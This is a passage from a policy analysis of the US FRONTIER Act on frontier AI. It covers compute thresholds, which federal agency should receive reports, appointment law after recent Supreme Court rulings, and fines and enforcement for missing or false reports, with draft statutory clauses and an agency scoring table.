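| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | None for basic duties; revenue and spending for heavier ones | Under Secretary, upward only |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | European Commission, in either direction |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue, for heavier duties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
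| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Revenue or spending, for all duties | Not settled; an agency reviews it yearly |

Anthropic would itself owe the duties it proposes, and it has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors. The design is still sound on this point, because the money test keeps small firms out and so allows a compute line ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's. In the threefold example, a line of 10^25 operations would still cover the cyberattack capability after two years, when reaching it took 1.1 × 10^25, but would stop covering it in the third year. The framework's weakness is that a company with little revenue that trained a very large model cheaply would owe nothing.

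### A clause with limits on both sides

A drafter could keep the FRONTIER Act's certainty for small companies and let the line move down for large ones.

> (a) The compute threshold is 10^26 operations. (b) The Under Secretary may by regulation raise the threshold to no more than one-tenth of the operations in the largest completed training run that a developer has reported under this Act. (c) The Under Secretary may by regulation lower the threshold to no less than 10^25 operations for developers that, together with their affiliates, spent at least $1,000,000,000 on AI development during the preceding 36 months. For all other developers, the threshold may not fall below 10^26 operations. (d) A regulation under this section takes effect 180 days after publication and does not excuse an earlier violation. (e) Each year the Under Secretary shall publish the number of developers and training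 runs above the threshold and state, with reasons, whether the threshold should rise, fall or stay the same.

Subsection (a) sets the threshold without requiring a rule, and the threshold stays in force if the Under Secretary never acts. Subsection (b) lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold to at most one-tenth of the largest training run to date, because a fixed cap would soon be outdated. If the largest run took 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold could rise to at most 1.3 × 10^26. If it took 5 × 10^26, one-tenth would be below the existing threshold, so no increase would be possible. An increase could never exempt a run more than a tenth the size of the largest, so an official could not make the law ineffective by raising the threshold. This protection would not depend on anyone having standing to sue.

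Subsection (c) lets the threshold fall to a fixed floor as training becomes more efficient, but only for companies that can afford the paperwork. Spending is the only test of which companies qualify, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell would be covered. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the floor would keep models of the original capability covered for about two years. Congress would then have to decide whether it still wanted reports on models that had become so cheap to build. The affiliates clause needs a definition that includes direct ownership.

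The delay in subsection (d) matters most when the threshold is lowered, because newly covered companies need time to prepare. Subsection (e) replaces the FRONTIER Act's two-year review with a yearly one and requires the Under Secretary to say so if the threshold should be lowered.

The ceiling depends on honest reports. A company could overstate the size of a run so that a friendly official could raise the threshold further. This would take both of them, and the cluster operator's report would show whether the machines could have done that much work.

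## Choosing the agency

The FRONTIER Act assigns most of its work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position that does not exist yet. Congress could instead send the reports to an agency that already has offices, staff and secure computers. The choice affects how long the law lasts, because companies can ignore a reporting duty for years if nobody at the agency reads the reports or follows up on missing ones.

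### Seven tests for an agency

An office that handled only notices of training runs and reports on clusters could be small, but one that also oversaw the FRONTIER Act's frameworks, audits and licenses would need a much larger staff. In either case, a good candidate would have:

- engineers who can tell whether a reported number of operations is plausible for a given cluster;
- the power to make companies answer, and practice in using it;
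- cleared staff and secure systems for a list of planned training runs that foreign spies would want;
- a record of finding and penalizing companies that break its rules;
- no duty to promote the industry it oversees;
- some distance from the White House;
- oversight by committees of Congress that want the law to work.

When choosing among existing agencies, experienced investigators and a working secure network count for more than the power to compel reports, because Congress can grant that power in one sentence but cannot create the other two by statute.

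The Atomic Energy Commission is a well-known example of the danger of mixing promotion with oversight. From 1954 it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of going easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The choice of agency also affects which committees handle the bill. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). BIS answers to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking in the Senate, so naming BIS could bring in another House committee that might delay the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

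### BIS, Energy and Homeland Security

BIS has done more work on compute reporting than any other agency. It sent out the only mandatory federal survey of large training runs, and it wrote the 2024 proposal for regular reports. It also licenses exports of advanced chips, so its staff know the hardware. Its agents investigate crimes, and it can impose heavy fines. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

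Most BIS experts work on exports, though, and few have trained a large model. The agency's chip work is also under attack in Congress. Lau and colleagues describe criticism from both parties of how the administration has policed chip sales to China, and a push for new investigations. A reporting duty at BIS would be drawn into that dispute.

The Energy Department has the strongest technical staff. Its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and their weapons scientists have kept nuclear secrets since the 1940s. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would place a mandatory testing program in the department and bar developers from releasing a model without taking part.

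But the department is also a customer and partner of the companies it would oversee, because its laboratories build AI supercomputers with chip makers and use AI to speed up research. It also has less experience policing software companies than BIS or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which should help the bill.

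Homeland Security has classified networks and a cybersecurity agency, CISA, but its record with a similar duty is discouraging. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In the meantime, companies did not have to file any reports under the law.

The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two White House offices to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, as Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes. Involving several agencies suits testing, which benefits from several kinds of secret knowledge. A filing duty works better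 with a single agency, so that companies know where to report and Congress can question one official if the reports go unread.

### CAISI and the Great American AI Act

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing the models themselves. The Commerce Department created it within NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let it test their models. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a narrower focus on national security. He did not need a vote in Congress because no statute had established the institute.

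The center's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, then reversed the decision. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over military use of the company's technology. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left within months.

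The June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have given CAISI a legal foundation. It required the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center within 60 days of enactment and appoint a director within three months after that. The Secretary first had to consult the White House science office and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, CAISI could also hire critical technical experts and pay them above the normal federal scale, and the draft authorized money for three years.

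The draft gave CAISI conflicting jobs. CAISI would receive reports of safety incidents and license the organizations that audit developers, but its stated purposes began with American leadership in AI research and included faster "secure innovation and adoption". NIST also depends on companies' goodwill, since most of its standards are voluntary. An engineer who has to ask a company for access is badly placed to report that company for failing to file a notice.

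A separate bill, H.R. 9363, continues this approach. A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the same part of the U.S. Code, with the Secretary acting through an Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, the department would have one Under Secretary in charge of a center for AI security and another Under Secretary for AI Security. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so the two officials would have to work out how to divide their responsibilities.

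### One line in the FRONTIER Act

The July House text creates the new Under Secretary post in one line of its definitions, which gives the title and lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official. The department's other Under Secretaries need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The drafters probably kept the June draft's method for choosing the CAISI director and changed only the title.

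Critics object that the bill creates an Under Secretary but no office. The June draft established an office, authorized money and granted special hiring powers, and the bill does none of these things. The Under Secretary's first rules are due 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for appointing anyone, so the rules could come due before the Under Secretary arrives. If the public had 45 days to comment and the staff needed another 45 to respond, the first drafts would have to be ready by day 90.

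The sponsors do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. Their summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, calls the Under Secretary "a new officer" and lists the post's duties but does not explain where the staff would come from. They could fairly reply that federal agencies can already hire ordinary staff with whatever money Congress provides, and that the Secretary could transfer CAISI's testers to the new office. Neither answer would let the office match AI companies' salaries. Trahan's rewrite may fix the problem.

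The way the Under Secretary is appointed also gives companies a constitutional argument against the rules. The Constitution lets a department head appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official supervises, but requires Senate confirmation for other officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary had too much final authority, and it fixed the problem by letting the confirmed head of the Patent Office review their decisions. The Under Secretary's appointment is easier to defend because the Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary at any time. But section 3 of the bill gives the rulemaking power to the Under Secretary and does not mention review by the Secretary, so a company fined under one of those rules would probably make this argument. Requiring Senate confirmation or expressly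 letting the Secretary review the rules would remove it.

S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, has a fuller design. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and BIS, would each have had to lend the office it proposed at least one employee for a year or more.

| | CAISI in the June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for setting up the office | 60 days | None | 180 days |
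| Who chooses its head | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | President, with Senate confirmation |
| Qualifications of its head | None stated | None stated | Experience and expertise in national security |
| Special hiring powers | Technical experts at higher pay | None | Up to 50 staff outside civil service law, at any pay |
| Required expertise | None stated | None stated | AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics |

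S. 5616 has weak points too. It required its Under Secretary to have a background in national security but did not require one in AI. It also let the Under Secretary remove those 50 employees "without regard to" civil service law, so a later appointee could have dismissed all of them in a day, including most of the people who understood the reports.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators from the president by creating independent commissions. Members served fixed, staggered terms, and the president could remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the FTC.

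On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). Trump had removed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, before their seven-year terms ended. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the ruling also lets the president dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

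A drafter could not avoid the ruling by creating a new commission with the same powers. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains. The Court classed filing civil suits for the United States as an executive power, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. An AI commission without the power to sue or to write and enforce rules would be of little use as a regulator.

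In another opinion by Roberts, the Court made an exception and did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Allows Trump to Fire FTC Member But Not Fed Director*. The justices had earlier described the Federal Reserve as a unique body with roots in the first national banks, a history that an AI commission would not have.

The FTC would be an attractive choice in some ways. It can order companies to file special reports, and in January 2024 it used that power to question Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI partnerships. It also helps run the merger-notice system, in which companies file confidentially before a deal and can face penalties for failing to file. That system is closer to a notice system for training runs than anything the other candidate agencies have run. The AI Foundation Model Transparency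 Act of 2023, a House bill, would have directed the FTC to write disclosure rules for large models. A new law would have to give the FTC authority over nonprofits, which it usually lacks, and the agency would probably need new systems for classified material.

The FTC's independence is now mostly gone. The law provides for five commissioners, but the agency has only two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that two days after the ruling, they voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Trump had asked for a statement on the subject in a December 2025 order.

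The case for a new independent body has also weakened. In a 2023 framework, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one to license advanced AI models, but they later turned to the Energy Department. A commission still has some value because members with different views may catch mistakes that one official would miss. But the president can now remove members until too few remain to hold a vote, so a commission may be easier to paralyze than an office with a single head.

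Congress could still create an independent body with less power. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a commission whose members Congress had helped appoint could gather and publish information but could not make rules or bring enforcement suits. By that logic, an office in the legislative branch could hold copies of all training-run notices, not only those with no other recipient, and tell Congress how many had arrived. The president could not fire its staff.

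At-will removal can help a reporting law as well as hurt it. A president elected in 2028 who wanted the law enforced could replace hostile commissioners on the first day. Under the old rule, that president might have had to wait years for their terms to end.

### Protections that remain

The ruling leaves Senate confirmation in place, and confirmation will matter more from January 2027, when the new Democratic majority will be able to reject a nominee who does not intend to carry out the law. Posts that require confirmation also fall under the Vacancies Act of 1998, which generally limits acting officials to 210 days when no nomination is pending. That limit does not apply to a post that the Secretary fills alone.

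Congress can also require the agency's head to have certain qualifications. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. President George W. Bush signed that law but objected that it limited his choice of nominees. Courts have rarely had to rule on such requirements, so the safest ones are broad enough to leave the president many candidates.

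A third protection is to give the duty to a named officer instead of the department. The president can still fire an officer who refuses to act, but the replacement has to sign the decision and defend it in court. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, has a stronger version of this protection. By law, its head must be specially qualified to manage an energy information system and does not need approval from anyone else in the department to collect or analyze data. The president appoints the head with Senate confirmation, so this avoids the problem in *Arthrex*.

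Congress could write the same protections into the FRONTIER Act:

> (a) The Department of Commerce shall have an Office of AI Security, headed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The President shall appoint the Under Secretary, with the advice and consent of the Senate, from among persons specially qualified by professional experience to evaluate AI systems or manage sensitive technical information. (b) Until the first Under Secretary takes office, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security shall perform the duties that this Act assigns to the Under Secretary. (c) The Under Secretary does not need the approval of any other officer of the Department to collect or analyze reports under this Act. (d) The Under Secretary may appoint technical staff without regard to General Schedule pay rates. Chapter 75 of title 5, United States Code, applies to the removal of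 those staff. (e) The Bureau of Industry and Security shall store reports under this Act on its secure systems until the Office has its own.

Subsection (b) puts the head of BIS in charge at first, so the 180-day deadlines would not run out while the Senate considered a nominee. If the BIS post were empty as well, the model clause on training-run notices would send filings to the Government Accountability Office. Subsection (c) covers only collection and analysis, because the Secretary can fairly claim a say in penalties and emergency orders. Subsection (d) allows the higher pay in S. 5616 but keeps the ordinary civil service procedures for dismissal, which would slow a purge but not stop a determined president.

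### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 0 (nothing useful) to 3 (strong). Staff, data security and enforcement experience count double because Congress cannot create them just by writing a law. The other four criteria count once, for a maximum of 30. Each candidate is scored as if it had the powers in the bill that proposes it or, for BIS, in its own 2024 proposal. New offices get the scores they would probably earn in their first two years.

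| Candidate | Staff (×2) | Data security (×2) | Enforcement (×2) | Power to compel | No promotional role | Independence | Committees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| FTC | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| BIS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Commerce office under the clause above | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Commerce office under S. 5616 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
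| Homeland Security | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| CAISI under the June 2026 draft | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| New independent body | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Commerce office under the FRONTIER Act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The top four totals are too close to decide which agency is best. Before *Slaughter*, the FTC would have scored 3 for independence and led with 22. A new independent body would have risen only to 12, because its main weakness is that it would have to be built from scratch. If data security counted triple, the Energy Department would lead with 23, followed by BIS and the FTC with 21 and the revised Commerce office with 20.

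The choice of agency should therefore depend heavily on what the reports contain. If the law mainly requires companies to publish risk frameworks and keep their promises, the FTC suits it best. The Energy Department or BIS is safer for confidential notices of planned training runs. The revised Commerce office scores two points below the leaders, but it needs only an amendment to a bill that members of both parties already support, an advantage the scores don't reflect. The office in the FRONTIER Act as introduced should not be the fallback, because it would have the heaviest duties of any candidate and the fewest means of carrying them out.

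## Penalties and enforcement

A company reluctant to file a report will weigh the trouble of filing against the chance of getting caught and the likely fine. Whichever agency receives the reports, Congress can influence that decision by defining the violations, setting the fines, choosing who may sue and deciding which records officials can see. The FRONTIER Act allows heavy fines for most late reports but gives officials few ways to discover that a report is missing.

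### Counting violations

The size of a fine can depend on how a court counts violations. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a businessman had filed five yearly reports on his foreign bank accounts late. The reports covered 272 accounts in total, and the government demanded $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the penalty applied to each late report instead, which reduced the maximum to $50,000.

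Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act contains most of the reporting duties. The U.S. House text sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The possible fine for a late or missing report therefore grows each day until the company files. The number of violations is less clear for a false report, because a court could count one on the day of publication or one for every day the report stays on the company's website.

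Violating the registration clause carries its own fine of $10,000 a day. But that clause is part of section 4, and the $1 million fine applies to any developer that "violates this section", so the government could ask for both. A court would probably allow only the daily fine, because judges usually let a specific clause override a general one. The sponsors should still state which they intend.

The ban on false statements covers only deployment reports, and only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. Separate clauses punish false information in a registration statement and misrepresentations in the report that a very large developer must send the Under Secretary after an independent assessment. No clause expressly punishes a false incident report or a false summary of the risks from internal use, although outsiders can least easily check those reports.

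State laws ban false statements more broadly. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in press interviews. The state does not have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same wording. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has a similar ban and exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

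The California and New York laws have a different weakness. Both require every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model and to report safety incidents. But only large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, face civil penalties for failing to do so. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act makes every frontier developer liable.

### One late report under six laws

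The table shows the most that a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could owe under each law for filing a required report 90 days late, assuming that the law covers the report and the company has no other violations.

| Law | Maximum penalty | 90 days late | Share of turnover | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most section 4 duties | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | 0.45% | US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in |
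| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day | $900,000 | 0.0045% | The same |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% | California Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | 0.005% | New York Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | 0.005% | Illinois Attorney General |
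| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% | European Commission |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $10,000 | 0.00005% | Federal prosecutors |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to register, or $90,000 in this case. The Defense Production Act penalty, which applied to the survey BIS sent in 2024, is a criminal penalty for willful refusal. A general federal law on fines probably raises the maximum for a company to $200,000.

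State legislators originally wanted much larger fines. An amendment to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with*.

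A company with $20 billion in turnover takes in about $55 million a day. The $90 million maximum would cost it less than two days of turnover, the European maximum would cost it 11 days, and the registration fine would cost it 24 minutes. The European maximum does not rise with each day of delay, although the Commission must consider how long the breach lasted when setting a fine. The FRONTIER Act's maximum would take 600 days to reach the European one.

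Fines are usually well below the maximum. Under the merger-notice law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a late filer could owe up to $53,088 a day in 2025. In 2016 the investment firm ValueAct agreed to pay $11 million for buying more than $2.5 billion of shares in two oil-service companies without filing. That was a record for failing to report under the Act.

These sums are enough to deter carelessness. A notice of a training run takes a few hours to prepare, so almost any fine that a company expects to pay would cost more than filing on time. The $1 million state fines might also be enough, given the added legal bills and embarrassment.

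Fines won't deter a company that has something serious to hide. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights from a company worth $500 billion, and the company expects the news to reduce its value by 2%, or $10 billion. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the government will find out and impose the maximum fine of $90 million, its expected fine for staying silent is $22.5 million. Even at the European ceiling, the expected fine would be only $150 million. The company would gain less from silence if it expected the theft to come out anyway, but a fine alone would still not persuade it to report. Congress needs other remedies for such cases, including court orders, personal liability and protection for employees who report.

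A flat daily fine has the opposite problem for small companies. A frontier developer with $10 million in yearly revenue could owe $90 million for the same 90-day delay, nine times its revenue. Congress could correct both problems by linking the fine to revenue:

> The court may impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 or 0.01 percent of the yearly gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, whichever is greater, for each day that a violation continues. A violation continues until the developer files the missing report or corrects the false statement. A developer owes no penalty for its first late report if the delay was not willful and it files within 30 days of the deadline.

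Under this clause, a company with $10 billion in revenue would face the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day, and the company in the example would face $2 million a day, or $180 million in total. The small developer's maximum penalty would fall to $2.25 million. The 30-day exception follows the practice of the merger authorities, who usually don't seek a fine for a first accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly.

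### Fines that are too high

Very high fines can make reports less useful. Suppose a company reports a critical safety incident within the 72-hour deadline, but the government later argues that it should have recognized the incident a week earlier. The company could owe $7 million. Its lawyers would tell it to report every odd event, especially since the bill does not define "loss of control". The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer, so a small staff could spend its time on false alarms.

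American law requires financial businesses, including banks, money transmitters and casinos, to report transactions that may involve money laundering, and they filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts argued in a 2011 article that excessive fines can leave the authorities worse informed, because banks protect themselves by reporting harmless transactions too. The risk of over-reporting is smaller for training-run notices, since a company either plans a run above the threshold or does not. Congress should therefore reserve the largest fines for missing notices and deliberate concealment, and be more lenient about the timing of incident reports.

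A company could also threaten to leave the country. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. He was objecting to the draft law's duties in general, not just its fines. Moving would not help a company much. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a company that moved its head office abroad would still owe reports as long as it sold to Americans. Relocation would be a bigger problem for detection, because American officials cannot easily inspect machines in another country.

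The Constitution limits how large a fine can be. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government wanted to keep all of the $357,144 that a man had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The Supreme Court held that this would be an excessive fine, partly because his only crime was a failure to report. The Court has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations, but a company facing a fine that grew every day for years over one late form would have reason to argue that it does.

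### Why the agency cannot simply collect a fine

The European Commission decides whether a company has broken the AI Act and how much it owes, subject to review by the EU's courts. American agencies once did much the same under many statutes. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in cases like those that English and early American courts of law decided. The Court put the SEC's case in this group because the fines were meant to punish, and noted that securities fraud closely resembles the older offense of fraud.

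Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that allow agencies to impose penalties. The Court limited the ruling on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone carriers to pay nearly $200 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid, then appealed, arguing that they had a right to a jury. The Court upheld the system by eight votes to one because an FCC order is not binding. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a carrier can refuse to pay without owing interest or an extra penalty. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning to a jury. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) notes that the Court relied partly on this explicit right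 to a jury.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury-trial problem by having the Attorney General or a state attorney general go to court from the start. The company can ask a jury to decide whether it broke the law, and the judge then decides the amount, as the Supreme Court held in a 1987 water pollution case. If Congress instead let the Under Secretary impose binding fines, courts might still uphold a fine for a late form, because that offense has no close counterpart in old English law, but they would probably reject a fine for a false report, because it resembles fraud. Companies could refuse to pay either kind of fine until the courts decided.

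Congress could add a non-binding order modeled on the FCC's. The Under Secretary would state which duty the company had broken, hear its reply and propose a fine, and many companies would pay to avoid a trial. But the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay, since they know nothing happens until the Justice Department sues.

Either way, the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. It may lack staff or have other priorities, and the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no formal part in the decision. The Federal Trade Commission has a way around this. It must first offer most penalty cases to the Attorney General, but it can file them itself if the Attorney General does not act within 45 days. A similar sentence would fit the FRONTIER Act:

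> If the Under Secretary refers a violation to the Attorney General in writing and the Attorney General does not sue within 60 days, the Under Secretary may sue to collect the penalty and to obtain an injunction.

The president can dismiss both officials, so this clause would help with a busy Justice Department but not a hostile White House.

On the day of the FCC ruling, the Supreme Court also declined to extend *Jarkesy* in a case about the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to recover illegal profits even where no investor had lost money. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) calls this power one of the commission's most effective tools. Congress could similarly let courts recover revenue that a company earned from a model while deliberately hiding a required report. That would remove the gain from concealment, which a daily fine may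 not do, though courts would have to determine which revenue came from the concealment.

### Suits by state attorneys general

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports can sue for the same penalties and injunctions as the federal Attorney General. This gives the law up to 50 more enforcers, most of them elected and many from a different party than the president. Congress cannot force state officials to carry out a federal program, but it can invite them to, as it did in the 1998 law on children's online privacy. In 2019, Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims under that law, $34 million of it to New York and the rest to the Federal Trade Commission.

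The opt-in is the weak point because it depends on rules that the Under Secretary may choose not to write. Congress could instead let a state attorney general opt in by letter. The bill should still require secure storage, because reports of stolen weights could leak from any state office that holds them.

Once a state has opted in, the case would proceed as follows:

- The state attorney general sends the complaint to the federal Attorney General and the Under Secretary before filing, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible.
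- The federal Attorney General may join the case, be heard on any issue and appeal.
- If the federal Attorney General files a separate case over the same violations, the court must pause the state's case on those violations.
- The state's case resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

The pause is meant to spare a company from defending two cases over one late report. But it has no time limit, so an Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could file a case and leave it idle. The Attorney General could also settle for a token sum, and if a court entered the settlement as a final judgment, it would probably be binding and end the state's case. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the states as enforcers but does not mention the pause.

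The Clean Water Act has a better rule for the private citizens who can sue polluters. A government case blocks theirs only if officials are "diligently prosecuting" it, and the citizens can join a government case in federal court. Congress could adapt it:

The stay of a State's case ends if the court finds that the Attorney General is not diligently prosecuting the same violation. The State may intervene in the Attorney General's case and object to any settlement. A State may keep the penalties it recovers.

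The bill does not specify who keeps the penalties, which under federal law normally go to the US Treasury. A state that had to pay its own lawyers and give up the proceeds would have little reason to bring a hard case.

Section 4 also contains a wrong cross-reference. It bars new state cases while a case filed by the Attorney General "under subparagraph (A)" is pending, but that subparagraph covers only suits by states. Read literally, the bar would never apply. The matching clause in section 5, on independent assessments, has the correct cross-reference.

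For now, state attorneys general could also enforce a federal reporting rule through state law, without federal permission. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a company can satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved. If the company then breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains for Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would probably remove this option by displacing the state duties.

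### Court orders and prison

A court order can be more powerful than a fine. Under section 4, either a state or the federal government can ask for "an injunction ensuring compliance". If a company disobeys the injunction, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for every further day of delay, with no maximum in the statute, and jail executives until they comply. Judges can issue injunctions without a jury because the Seventh Amendment doesn't cover them.

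An injunction would enforce the registration duty much more effectively than the fine of $10,000 a day. Large developers must register before working on frontier models, so a judge could order an unregistered developer to stop using its models until it registers. The company in the example has revenue of $55 million a day, so it would register at once.

To get an ordinary injunction, the government usually has to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. Section 8 of the bill removes that requirement for emergency orders. Congress should also remove it for orders to file overdue reports, so that a judge need only decide whether the report was due and whether the company filed it.

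The bill has criminal penalties only for willful violations of emergency orders. But a general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, with a sentence of up to five years. That law would cover a false training-run notice or incident report, but it is much harder to use against a company that files nothing. An executive who wants to conceal a theft of model weights would therefore be safer filing no report, which would probably bring only a company fine, than filing a false one, which could bring a prison sentence.

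Congress could remove that advantage by punishing willful silence too:

> A responsible officer shall sign each report and certify that it is accurate to the best of the officer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry. An officer who knows that a report is due and willfully prevents its filing, or who certifies a report knowing that it is materially false, shall be fined under title 18, United States Code, imprisoned for not more than five years, or both.

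Chief executives of listed companies have certified their financial reports under threat of prison since 2002. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, also relied on perjury penalties, according to a digest from the California Legislature. Engineers may write down fewer doubts if prosecutors might read them later. The clause limits that risk by covering only officers who act deliberately, so an honest miscount of operations would not be a crime.

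### Finding runs that nobody reported

Penalties work only if the government can tell that a report is missing. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas or inspect records. The Attorney General could demand documents after filing a case, but would need enough evidence to file it. BIS had more power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows officials to inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, though the fine for refusing is very small.

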